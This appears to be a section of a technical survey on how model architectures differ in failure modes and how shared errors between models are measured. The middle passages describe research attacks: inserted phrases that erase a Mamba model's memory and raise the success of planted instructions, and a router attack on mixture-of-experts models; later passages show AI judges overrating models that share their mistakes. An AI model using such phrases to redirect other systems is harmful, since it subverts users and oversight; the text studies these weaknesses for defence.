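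A recurrent model's performance depends heavily on whether the question comes before or after the text. If the question comes first, the model can store only the matching part and ignore the rest. On a small lookup task with the question first, recurrent models handled longer inputs perfectly and beat transformers with ALiBi or no positional encoding. It's therefore worth testing a recurrent model in both orders. If it fails only when the question comes last, its limited memory is the likely reason.

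### Following a sequence of swaps

Five cups sit in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 5. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. The ball ends up in position 3. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in position 1, so counting the swaps isn't enough to find the ball.

A person can solve this by remembering where the ball is and updating that after each swap. An ordinary recurrent network can do the same with a single layer. A transformer processes all the swaps together. It could combine neighbouring swaps in one layer, combine the results in the next, and so on, but then 8 swaps take three layers and 1,000 take ten. Earlier work proved that no fixed number of layers is enough for every length if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. This widely believed conjecture is roughly that some step-by-step computations can't be done in a fixed number of parallel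 steps.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) prove in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that Mamba and its predecessor S4 have the same limit, although state space models look as if they should avoid it. Mamba multiplies each number in its memory by a separate factor, so it can keep a number or let it fade but can't move it to another slot. S4 applies the same update for every token.

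They then trained several designs to combine rearrangements of five objects and recorded how many layers each needed for 90% accuracy. An ordinary recurrent network needed only one layer at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the sequences grew, although S4 and Mamba often needed fewer than the transformer. All three needed extra layers even for an easier task that the proof doesn't rule out, so part of the difficulty may come from training.

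The weakness therefore also occurs in Mamba, so it can't be specific to attention, but not all recurrent models have it. When Merrill and colleagues changed S4 to use a full update matrix that depended on the current token, a single layer solved the task. Since they changed little else, this is good evidence that the update rule caused the failure.

### What later recurrent designs changed

Later designs fix the problem with a more flexible update rule. Take a memory with two slots and a ball in the first, written (1, 0). DeltaNet, a recurrent design, multiplies its memory by the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where the direction k and the strength β depend on the current token. If k = (1, −1)/√2, then

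- β = 1 turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), which loses track of the ball;
- β = 2 turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), which is a swap.

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) explains that the update scales one direction of the memory by 1 − β. If β can't exceed 1, this factor is never negative and the model can't perform swaps. *M²RNN* (2026) reports that models limited to positive factors can't even track whether a light is on after a series of flips. Whether a design has this weakness can therefore depend on the range allowed for this one factor.

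Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the range in *Olmo Hybrid* but note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 still use the narrower one. Extending the range also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the task. In *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), recent recurrent designs trained on 128 steps and tested on 512 all had low accuracy on rearrangements of five objects. Some newer forms of attention can also track changing states, according to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026).

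These recurrent designs still have a fixed-size memory, the main reason to add attention layers. The *Olmo Hybrid* paper describes a task that needs both abilities. A program stores a long list and several positions in it, swaps the positions many times, and then reads the list at one of them. Under the same conjecture, neither a transformer nor a purely recurrent model can do this at every length, but a hybrid can. In small experiments, the hybrid stayed accurate as the task grew, while the other two got worse.

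Merrill and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid to compare with Olmo 3, a transformer of almost the same size. On RULER, a set of long-text tests, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. However, the two models used different methods to extend their context. When both used YaRN, the hybrid scored 76.9, which reduces the gap from 14 points to 6. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher than the hybrid, 95.8 to 92.8. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to nearby tokens, and a transformer with full attention in every layer might do better on long texts.

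### Sporadic errors in the flip-flop task

Transformers also make mistakes on a task that a two-layer transformer can solve in theory. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained models on sequences of three kinds of instruction, each paired with a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the digit, "ignore" does nothing, and "read" must return the last stored digit. After "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read", the answer is 1.

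The training sequences had 512 symbols, and about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The transformers seemed to learn the task perfectly, but they made occasional errors on sequences with 98% "ignore", where the last stored digit may be far back, and on sequences with 10% "ignore", where the model must pick out the last stored digit from among many. Error rates varied widely between random seeds and even within one training run. A one-layer LSTM, trained on a twentieth as many examples, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

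Attention dilution can explain some of the errors, but in others the model attended strongly to the wrong "write" instruction. Liu and colleagues tried a training penalty that concentrated attention more. It cut errors by about a factor of ten in the best cases, but some of the remaining errors came from attention concentrated in the wrong place.

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers with many sizes, positional encodings and training settings. Training on the rare kinds of sequence reduced errors far more than any other change. In 6 of 25 runs it left no detectable errors, and the other runs made far fewer than before. The architecture seems to affect how reliably a model learns the rule from limited examples, but better data can remove most of the failure.

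The LSTM's results are also a reason not to rank designs on one task. It remembered a single digit perfectly, but in Jelassi and colleagues' tests it couldn't learn to copy strings of 300 letters at all. Liu and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that similar glitches cause some of the factual errors large language models make about text in their prompts.

### Whether pretraining removes the limits

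Most of these experiments use small models trained on one task, and training on huge amounts of text might remove the weaknesses. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested this with copying and retrieval tasks. By the C-RASP account, a transformer should handle longer inputs when it copies a string without repeats, or when it finds the token next to the first occurrence of a given symbol. It should fail on longer inputs when the string has repeats, or when it must find the token next to the last occurrence. Retrieval from the last occurrence is essentially the flip-flop task.

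They first gave the tasks to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 70 billion parameters, using strings of 10 to 50 characters. The models copied strings with repeats almost perfectly, although according to the theory that should be hard to extend to longer strings. They did poorly at finding the neighbour of a first occurrence, which should be easy.

They were also better at finding the token to the right of a symbol than the one to its left, although the theory treats the two as equally hard. This is probably because ordinary text gives a model more practice at continuing forwards. Attention heads that retrieve the next token were stronger than heads that retrieve the previous one. Removing the first kind ruined forward copying but barely affected backward copying, and removing the second kind did the opposite.

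Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. The left-right gap largely disappeared. The model was perfect on every task that should be easy under the theory and lost accuracy on every task that should be hard. Fine-tuning could remove the preference that pretraining had produced, but pretraining hadn't removed the limit on generalizing to longer inputs.

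The larger models showed signs of the same limit. When they copied 500-token paragraphs of meaningless Latin, errors almost always began at a token with more than one possible continuation in the paragraph. Yet they copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, probably because the meaning helped them track their position in the text. Copying tests that use only natural text may therefore miss errors that would appear with identification codes or DNA sequences.

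The fine-tuning result comes from a single model with absolute positional encoding, and includes only runs that fitted the training data perfectly. Veitsman and colleagues did not test any recurrent models. Their experiments are evidence that a limit of transformers can survive pretraining, but other designs may well have the same limit or a worse one.

### Inputs that overwrite a recurrent memory

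A recurrent model can't attend to earlier text as a transformer can, so an attacker may be able to erase that text from the model's memory. In Mamba, each token determines how much of the old memory is kept. If an inserted phrase halves the memory at every token, six tokens leave 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, of the original.

In January 2026, Le Mercier and colleagues tested this with prompts that contained a research abstract, a short inserted phrase, six other abstracts, and true-or-false questions about the first abstract. They compared Mamba-2.8b with the Pythia model of the same size. They also tested SmolLM3-3B, a stronger transformer, and Jamba-1.7-Mini, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid in which seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

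| Model | Design | No inserted phrase | Range over seven plain-language phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | Recurrent | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

Five of the seven phrases significantly reduced Mamba's accuracy. The comparison with Pythia is of limited use, because Pythia's accuracy was near chance before the attack and could not fall much further. SmolLM3 started with much higher accuracy and lost almost none of it, but it was instruction-tuned and Mamba was not. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size that would allow a fair comparison.

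The claim that the weakness is architectural rests mainly on evidence about its mechanism. Phrases with no mention of forgetting also lowered Mamba's accuracy, so the model wasn't simply following an instruction. Mamba's failures also coincided with unusually strong activity in some of its middle layers, which later work used to detect the inputs that cause them.

Mamba-2, a later version, mostly withstood the original phrases, but a new search aimed at Mamba-2 found others that reduced its performance to chance. Like the Go programs, it resisted the old attack but was still vulnerable.

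It is less clear whether hybrids share the weakness. Jamba withstood all seven plain-language phrases. An input found by automated search reduced it to guessing, but the same input also broke Pythia, a transformer with no recurrent memory. The paper's abstract contrasts Jamba's collapse with the resistance of pure transformers, but only the three instruction-tuned ones resisted. Le Mercier and colleagues suspect that the input worked partly through another mechanism, because it contained a special end-of-text token. The score of Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid built on Mamba-2, fell from 0.89 to 0.68 with one of the seven phrases and improved with the other six.

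They also placed similar phrases before planted instructions to test whether models would follow those instructions more often. With a combination of phrases, the success rate rose from 49% to 74% on Jamba and from 40% to 51% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but fell from 27% to 17% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. They take this as evidence of a weakness specific to state space models. But one type of phrase used alone raised the rate from 49% to 71% on Jamba and from 27% to 40% on the larger Llama, almost the same proportional increase. Much of the attack's success on Jamba may therefore come from something that also works on transformers.

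### When a larger rise in error isn't a ranking

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found a large difference between a Mamba model and a transformer when they disturbed the inputs, but they decline to draw the obvious conclusion from it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, they trained the two models, which were of comparable size, to predict share returns over the next five days. They then measured the average squared error on the disturbed inputs.

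| Inputs | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Strongest random noise | 0.0325 | 0.0019 |
| Strongest adversarial change | 0.0314 | 0.0034 |

Mamba's error rose about seventeenfold under attack, while the transformer's less than doubled. But even without an attack, both models predicted returns only about as well as always guessing the average return, or slightly worse. A program that always guessed the average would look perfectly robust in this test because it ignores its inputs, and the transformer's steady error under noise may mean that it was doing something similar. Roy and colleagues therefore report only that the two models respond differently. Testers should check that both models beat a constant guess before comparing their robustness.

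Results are more mixed for image classifiers that can do their task. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained four pure state space models and Mega, which adds attention. The models read small images pixel by pixel. With one training method, Mega classified 37.5% of images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 27 to 33% for the others. With another method, it classified 25.8% correctly, compared with 29 to 33% for the others.

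Qi and colleagues conclude that attention helps state space models benefit from adversarial training but also makes them overfit to the attacks used in training. Mega was clearly the most accurate model on unaltered images, but its robustness against the strongest attack depended on the training method, much as the ranking of vision transformers and convolutional networks did.

### Learning "A is B" but not "B is A"

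The left-right gap in *Born a Transformer* concerns text in the prompt. A different failure affects facts learned in training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on invented facts of the form "A is B". The models could usually complete the fact in that direction, but when given B, they were no more likely to produce A than a random name. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts, as it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models can usually work out the reverse when "A is B" is in the prompt.

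When A comes before B in a passage, a model that predicts text from left to right is trained to produce B from A, but not A from B. A diffusion language model is trained to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, so it sometimes has to recover A from B. To generate text, it starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several rounds.

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie et al., 2025) tested whether this helps by asking LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, for the next or the previous line of well-known Chinese poems. LLaDA did almost as well backwards as forwards. It beat GPT-4o at giving the previous line, but GPT-4o was far better at giving the next one. The models differ in size and training data, and recalling a line of verse isn't quite the same as reversing a fact, but the small gap between LLaDA's two scores is what the explanation predicts.

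LLaDA is a transformer without a causal mask, so its success isn't evidence that attention causes the reversal curse. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) trained left-to-right models on text in both normal and reversed order, and they did far better on reversed questions with no change to their design. The failure therefore seems to depend more on what the model is trained to predict than on its architecture.

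### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has a router, which an ordinary transformer lacks, to decide which parts of the network, or experts, process each token. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) demonstrated an attack on the router in a small experiment. Some routers limit how many tokens each expert can take from all the requests processed together, so one user's request can use up an expert's capacity and change the answer to someone else's.

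An ordinary transformer has no such limit for an attacker to exhaust, so it can't have this weakness. Mixture-of-experts models whose routers have no shared limit also avoid it. A different routing rule fixes the weakness without changing the experts.

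## Measuring whether different architectures make the same errors

A convolutional network and a transformer that each misread 20% of road signs might misread the same signs or different ones. If they misread the same signs, running both networks side by side adds little protection, and the cause probably isn't specific to either architecture.

To check whether two models make the same errors, a tester gives them the same items, records which ones each model gets right, and compares the two lists. To compare their adversarial errors, the tester creates new attacks against each model and checks whether they succeed on the same original images.

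### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong. But accurate models often agree by chance. If two models are each 80% accurate and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. If each is 95% accurate, they agree on 90.5%.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that corrects for this. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters, to the lists of right and wrong answers:

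κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two 80% models agree on 86% of items, κ = (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.56. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, 1 means the models are always right and wrong together, and a negative value means they tend to err on different items. Here, both models are wrong on 13% of items, about three times the 4% expected by chance.

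Small test sets make kappa unreliable. With 160 items, two unrelated models at 80% accuracy can easily get a kappa from about −0.15 to 0.15. Geirhos and colleagues therefore simulate many pairs of unrelated models to find the range of kappa expected by chance.

Kappa also can't reach 1 when the accuracies differ. A model with 90% accuracy and one with 70% can agree on at most 80% of items, which caps kappa at 0.41. Kappa is therefore best used to compare models of similar accuracy.

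### When the wrong answers match

Error consistency ignores what the wrong answers were. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) asked five commercial models what $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. The right answer is $53,892.27. ChatGPT-5 answered $53,908.65, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered $53,906.50 and DeepSeek V3.2 answered $53,890.45. Error consistency counts these three models as agreeing because all three were wrong, but a user who compared their answers would see that something was wrong.

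*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) takes the questions that two models both get wrong and measures the share on which they give the same wrong answer. If the models picked wrong answers at random, this share would be 1/3 for questions with four options and 1/9 for questions with ten.

This measure leaves out how often both models err. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore also tracks joint failure, the chance that both models are wrong given that at least one is. For the two 80% models above, joint failure is 13 out of 27, or 48%. It would be 11% if their errors were independent.

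*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) combines both aspects in one score, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). For a multiple-choice test with k options, CAPA is calculated as follows.

1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
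2. Find the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, p₁ and p₂. Chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1).
3. Put both numbers into the kappa formula.

If only the chosen answers are known, each gets a probability of 1. Suppose the questions in the example have four options, and the two models give the same wrong answer on 9% of all questions and different wrong answers on 4%. Observed agreement is then 73% + 9% = 82%, and chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 65.3%. The score is 0.48, which is lower than the error consistency of 0.56 because different wrong answers no longer count as agreement.

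Two identical models score 0 on CAPA if they spread their probability evenly over all options, so a low score may reflect uncertainty as well as real differences between the models.

| Measure | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Error consistency | Only right and wrong are on record, there are just two possible answers, or the question is whether the same items are hard for both models |
| Agreement when both err, reported with joint failure | The models vote, or an alarm goes off when their answers differ |
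| CAPA | A multiple-choice test with known probabilities, where one overall score is needed |
| Correlation of errors | The answers are numbers, such as forecasts or estimates |

### Convolutional networks and people

Geirhos and colleagues developed error consistency to test whether image classifiers process images as people do. They compared 16 convolutional networks with human volunteers, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Both groups recognise ordinary photographs nearly perfectly, which leaves few errors to compare, so most of the pictures were unusual, such as line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

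On all three kinds of unusual picture, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. On the line drawings and the pictures with swapped textures, the consistency between the networks' errors and people's was close to zero. The pictures that the networks got wrong were therefore not simply hard for everyone.

Networks from the same family were somewhat more consistent with one another on average, but family mattered less than one might expect. On the line drawings, the most consistent pair, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, had a kappa of 0.79, although they come from different families and have 121 and 18 layers. CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections modelled on the brain, had a kappa of 0.71 with ResNet-50 on the pictures with swapped textures. Its consistency with people was 0.07, the same as ResNet-50's, while people scored 0.33 with one another.

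All these networks use convolutions and were trained on ImageNet, so the experiment can't show whether the shared errors came from convolution or from the training images. Distinguishing the two requires testing networks without convolutions and models trained on other data.

### From a new seed to a new dataset

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared the errors of 82 image models, including several vision transformers. They paired a standard ResNet-50 with increasingly different models, from a copy with a new random seed to models trained on entirely different images. For the main comparison, they used only models with 74 to 78% accuracy on ImageNet. For each pair, they counted the images that only one model got right.

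The table gives these figures for several models paired with ResNet-50, along with kappa calculated from the figures and the models' accuracies. The last column gives the accuracy after averaging the two models' predictions. ResNet-50 alone scores about 76%.

| Partner of ResNet-50 | Only one model right | κ | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with a new seed | 8.5% | 0.77 | 77.3% |
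| Average of 17 other architectures | 11.7% | 0.67 | 78.6% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 14.7% | 0.60 | 78.9% |
| SimCLR, trained with a different objective | 12.8% | 0.65 | 78.4% |
| CLIP-L, different objective and images | 21.4% | 0.41 | 83.2% |
| ALIGN, different objective and images | 23.0% | 0.37 | 83.4% |

Changing the architecture made more difference than changing settings such as the learning rate or dropout, but much less than changing both the training images and the objective. When only those settings changed, 8.5 to 11.3% of images had just one model right. SimCLR, which learned from ImageNet by matching altered copies of the same picture, differed from ResNet-50 about as much as a typical new architecture did.

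The vision transformer differed most among the 17 architectures. The others were convolutional, and the most different of them, Inception-V3, reached 12.7%. Switching from convolution to attention therefore seems to change errors more than switching between convolutional designs. But the effect isn't the same for every transformer. Another vision transformer, ViT-S/16, reached only 12.5%, even though it was also trained on a larger set of images.

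These steps changed more than one thing at a time. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues adapted the training settings to each architecture, and the models trained on different images usually also had a different objective and architecture. The 11.7% therefore includes some effect of the training settings, and the large effect of CLIP and ALIGN isn't due to the images alone.

CLIP was better than ResNet-50 on man-made objects and worse on animals and other natural subjects. EfficientNet, which has a different architecture from ResNet-50 but was trained on the same images, showed no such pattern. Even separately trained copies of one architecture don't learn exactly the same features. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023) found that copies with more learned features in common tend to share more errors.

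### Shared errors in 349 language models

Kim and colleagues analyzed published answers from 349 open language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Every pair was above the random rate. In a separate set of 71 models, including commercial ones, tested on questions with four options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

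Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared feature adds to the agreement rate when the others stay fixed. For the 349 models, sharing an architecture added 7.6 percentage points and sharing a company added 6.6. Whether a model was a mixture of experts made no detectable difference.

Accuracy also mattered. By their estimates, two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 5 percentage points more often than two average models, and at two standard deviations the difference is over 14 points. So two very accurate models with different architectures and makers can have more errors in common than two average models that share an architecture.

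The figure for architecture needs careful interpretation because "architecture" here means the software class that loads a model, such as LlamaForCausalLM or Qwen2ForCausalLM. Both names refer to transformers with similar designs. The list also includes many fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base models, such as Qwen2.5-14B, so two models with the same label often started from the same pretrained weights.

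The label doesn't correspond exactly to shared weights, either. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model has the Llama label although DeepSeek trained it separately, and a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-3-medium has the Mistral label, unlike the original. The 7.6 points are therefore partly an effect of shared weights, and the effect of the design alone may be much smaller. A better test would separate pairs that share a label and pretrained weights from pairs that share only the label.

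Goel and colleagues measured CAPA between Falcon3 Mamba (a state space model), the Falcon3 transformer from the same maker, and transformers from the Llama and Mistral families.

| Pair | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

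Among the base versions, the two Falcon models are more alike than transformers from different makers, which suggests that sharing a maker matters more than sharing an architecture. Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning.

The instruction-tuned versions fit this pattern less well. Among them, transformers from different makers are the most alike, and Mamba is much less similar to Llama and Mistral than the Falcon transformer is. The reason could be architecture, but it could also be accuracy, which Kim and colleagues list as 41% for the tuned Falcon transformer and 34% for the tuned Mamba. One Mamba model in each column is too few to tell how much a change of architecture reduces shared errors in language models.

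### More capable models

Goel and colleagues also tested whether similarity changes with capability. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's similarity to models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both question sets. The rise was steeper for instruction-tuned models, perhaps because developers tune them on similar data.

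Measurements on newer models mostly find high overlap too, though it varies with the task.

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.
- *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. This was a narrow task with 34 estimated quantities.
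- Herambourg and colleagues found correlations of about 0.40 to 0.65 between five companies' models on 500 everyday calculations. The models often failed on the same problems but made different kinds of mistake.
- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks. It measured how far responses drifted, not whether answers were wrong, so the figure isn't directly comparable.

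None of these studies deliberately varied the architecture. They show that models from competing companies can share many errors, but not whether models with a design other than the transformer would share fewer of them.

### Hard questions and wrong labels

Two models can get the same question wrong because it is hard, even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose both models always get the easy half of a test right. On the hard half, each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. Both models are 80% accurate, and they agree on all of the easy half and 52% of the hard half, or 76% of the test. Kappa is 0.25, entirely because the questions differ in difficulty.

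Very easy and very hard items can also hide differences between architectures. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) examines images that every model or no model classifies correctly. Any two models agree on those images, so only the remaining images can distinguish them.

Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain their trend. They grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and found that similarity was only slightly higher among the hardest ones, which makes difficulty an unlikely explanation. Their measure of difficulty is limited, though, because a question that models fail due to a shared weakness also counts as hard. Geirhos and colleagues' comparison with people avoids this problem because its measure of difficulty doesn't depend on the networks.

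Wrong labels inflate measures of shared errors more as models improve. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate with unrelated errors, and 5% of the questions, each with four options, have the wrong answer marked as correct. On most of those mislabeled questions, both models give the true answer and are marked wrong. They would appear to give the same wrong answer on about 78% of the questions where both are marked wrong, when the real rate is 33%. This could explain some of the rise in shared errors among accurate models, and accounting for question difficulty doesn't rule it out.

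Wrong labels don't always explain shared errors, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough estimates of quantities and flagged 5.5% of its answer key as possibly wrong. Removing those items changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

The format of a test can also create shared errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 language models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. Two pairs of near-duplicate models may also account for part of the remaining pattern.

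A tester can reduce these problems in several ways:

- have people check the questions that most models get wrong, and remove those with wrong labels;
- put the answer options in a different order in each run;
- remove near-duplicate models;
- replace the random rate with one for each question, based on how often other models' wrong answers match there, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* does;
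- test a twin with the same architecture on the same items, so that difficulty and labels affect both comparisons.

### What a different architecture adds to an ensemble or a judge

Combining image classifiers with different architectures helps a little. In Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' experiment, pairing ResNet-50 with a second copy raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Pairing it with a different architecture added a further 1.3 points on average, and pairing it with ALIGN, which has a different objective and training images, added about 6 points more than the copy did. Hwang and colleagues' ensembles, which mixed models that resisted each other's attacks, had a similarly small advantage over unmixed ones.

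Pairing a model with a weaker one can still help if the weaker model's training was different enough. Pairing ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP that has 63% accuracy raised accuracy to about 78%, more than pairing it with the second copy did. With a limited budget, it therefore makes sense to look for a model with different training data before one with a different architecture.

For language models, adding more models soon stops reducing error much. When errors have an average correlation r, averaging the answers of n models reduces random error only as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent models would. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models, so 30 answers from different models are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.59), or about 1.65, independent answers. Thirty answers from the same model, with a correlation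 of 0.91, are equivalent to about 1.1. Mixing models therefore helps, but at a correlation of 0.59, no number of models can be equivalent to more than 1.7 independent ones. Models from the same family were not detectably more correlated than others, so choosing from different families would not have raised that limit noticeably.

Shared errors also distort the results when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges, treating each judge's answers as the answer key for other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company or family.

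A rough calculation shows how much a different architecture might help here. Suppose a judge is 80% accurate, the model it grades is 60% accurate, and the judge knows everything the model knows. Both are then wrong on 20% of questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge rates the model at 72% instead of 60%. Lowering that match rate by 7.6 points, Kim and colleagues' full estimate for the effect of a shared architecture, would lower the rating only to about 70.5%.

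Goel and colleagues found the same bias in judges that graded free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the much smaller Qwen model scored 41%. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models with errors like their own, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy.

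Picking a judge from another family reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against known correct answers, separately for every model it grades.

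## Finding the cause of a weakness that architectures share

If fresh attacks expose the same failure in a convolutional network and a transformer, the cause is probably something they share. There are several possible causes, and each leads to different predictions.

- If the cause is in the data, networks with different designs should pick up the same fragile patterns. Attacks should transfer between them, and editing the data should change how vulnerable they are.
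- If the cause is the training objective, attacks should transfer between architectures that share an objective and fail between copies of one architecture with different objectives.
- If the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional inputs, every classifier for the data should be vulnerable, but different classifiers needn't fail on the same altered inputs.
- If the cause is overfitting, vulnerability should grow as training goes on, especially when some labels are wrong.
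- If the cause is crowding, meaning that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, extra dimensions should make it harder to attack even with the same data.

These causes can also combine, and the evidence suggests that they do.

### Fragile patterns in the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that attacks often exploit real patterns. Suppose a texture too faint for people to see is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use the texture, and an attacker can add or remove it with a tiny change.

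They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. The fragile patterns are useful but not robustly useful.

To test whether networks rely on such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong to a person.

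1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, either at random or by taking the next class on the list.
3. Alter the image slightly so that the network assigns it to the new class. The limit is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2.3 of its 255 brightness levels.
4. Relabel the image with the new class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the relabelled images.
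6. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

They also did this with a version of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on grouped ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the training set for the last row, every picture of a dog has the label "frog", so a network that learned what people see would label unaltered photographs of dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The new network must have learned from the small alterations, and what it learned also applies to unaltered photographs.

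Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the "next class" images made with ResNet-50. ResNet-50's attacks transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from these images. This supports the idea that attacks transfer because networks share fragile patterns. It also means some architectures learn a given network's patterns more readily than others, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

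In another experiment, they tried to remove the fragile patterns. They rebuilt each training image to produce nearly the same activity as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images classified 21.9% of attacked test images correctly, compared with 0% for ordinary training on the original images and 70.9% for adversarial training. The results were similar when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to rebuild the images.

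Changing only the data therefore made networks more robust, but it closed less than a third of the gap. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger shortfall with a stronger attack, which could change each pixel value by up to eight levels. The network trained on rebuilt images scored 2.0%, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. The paper found that the new network still relied on fragile patterns, which remained in the rebuilt images.

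### Objections to the relabelling experiment

An attack might slightly strengthen visible patterns as well as invisible ones, and the new network could learn from the visible ones. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on only the robust, visible patterns. When the new labels were random, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so visible patterns explain part of the 63.3%. When each new label was the next class, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so visible patterns don't explain the 43.7% result.

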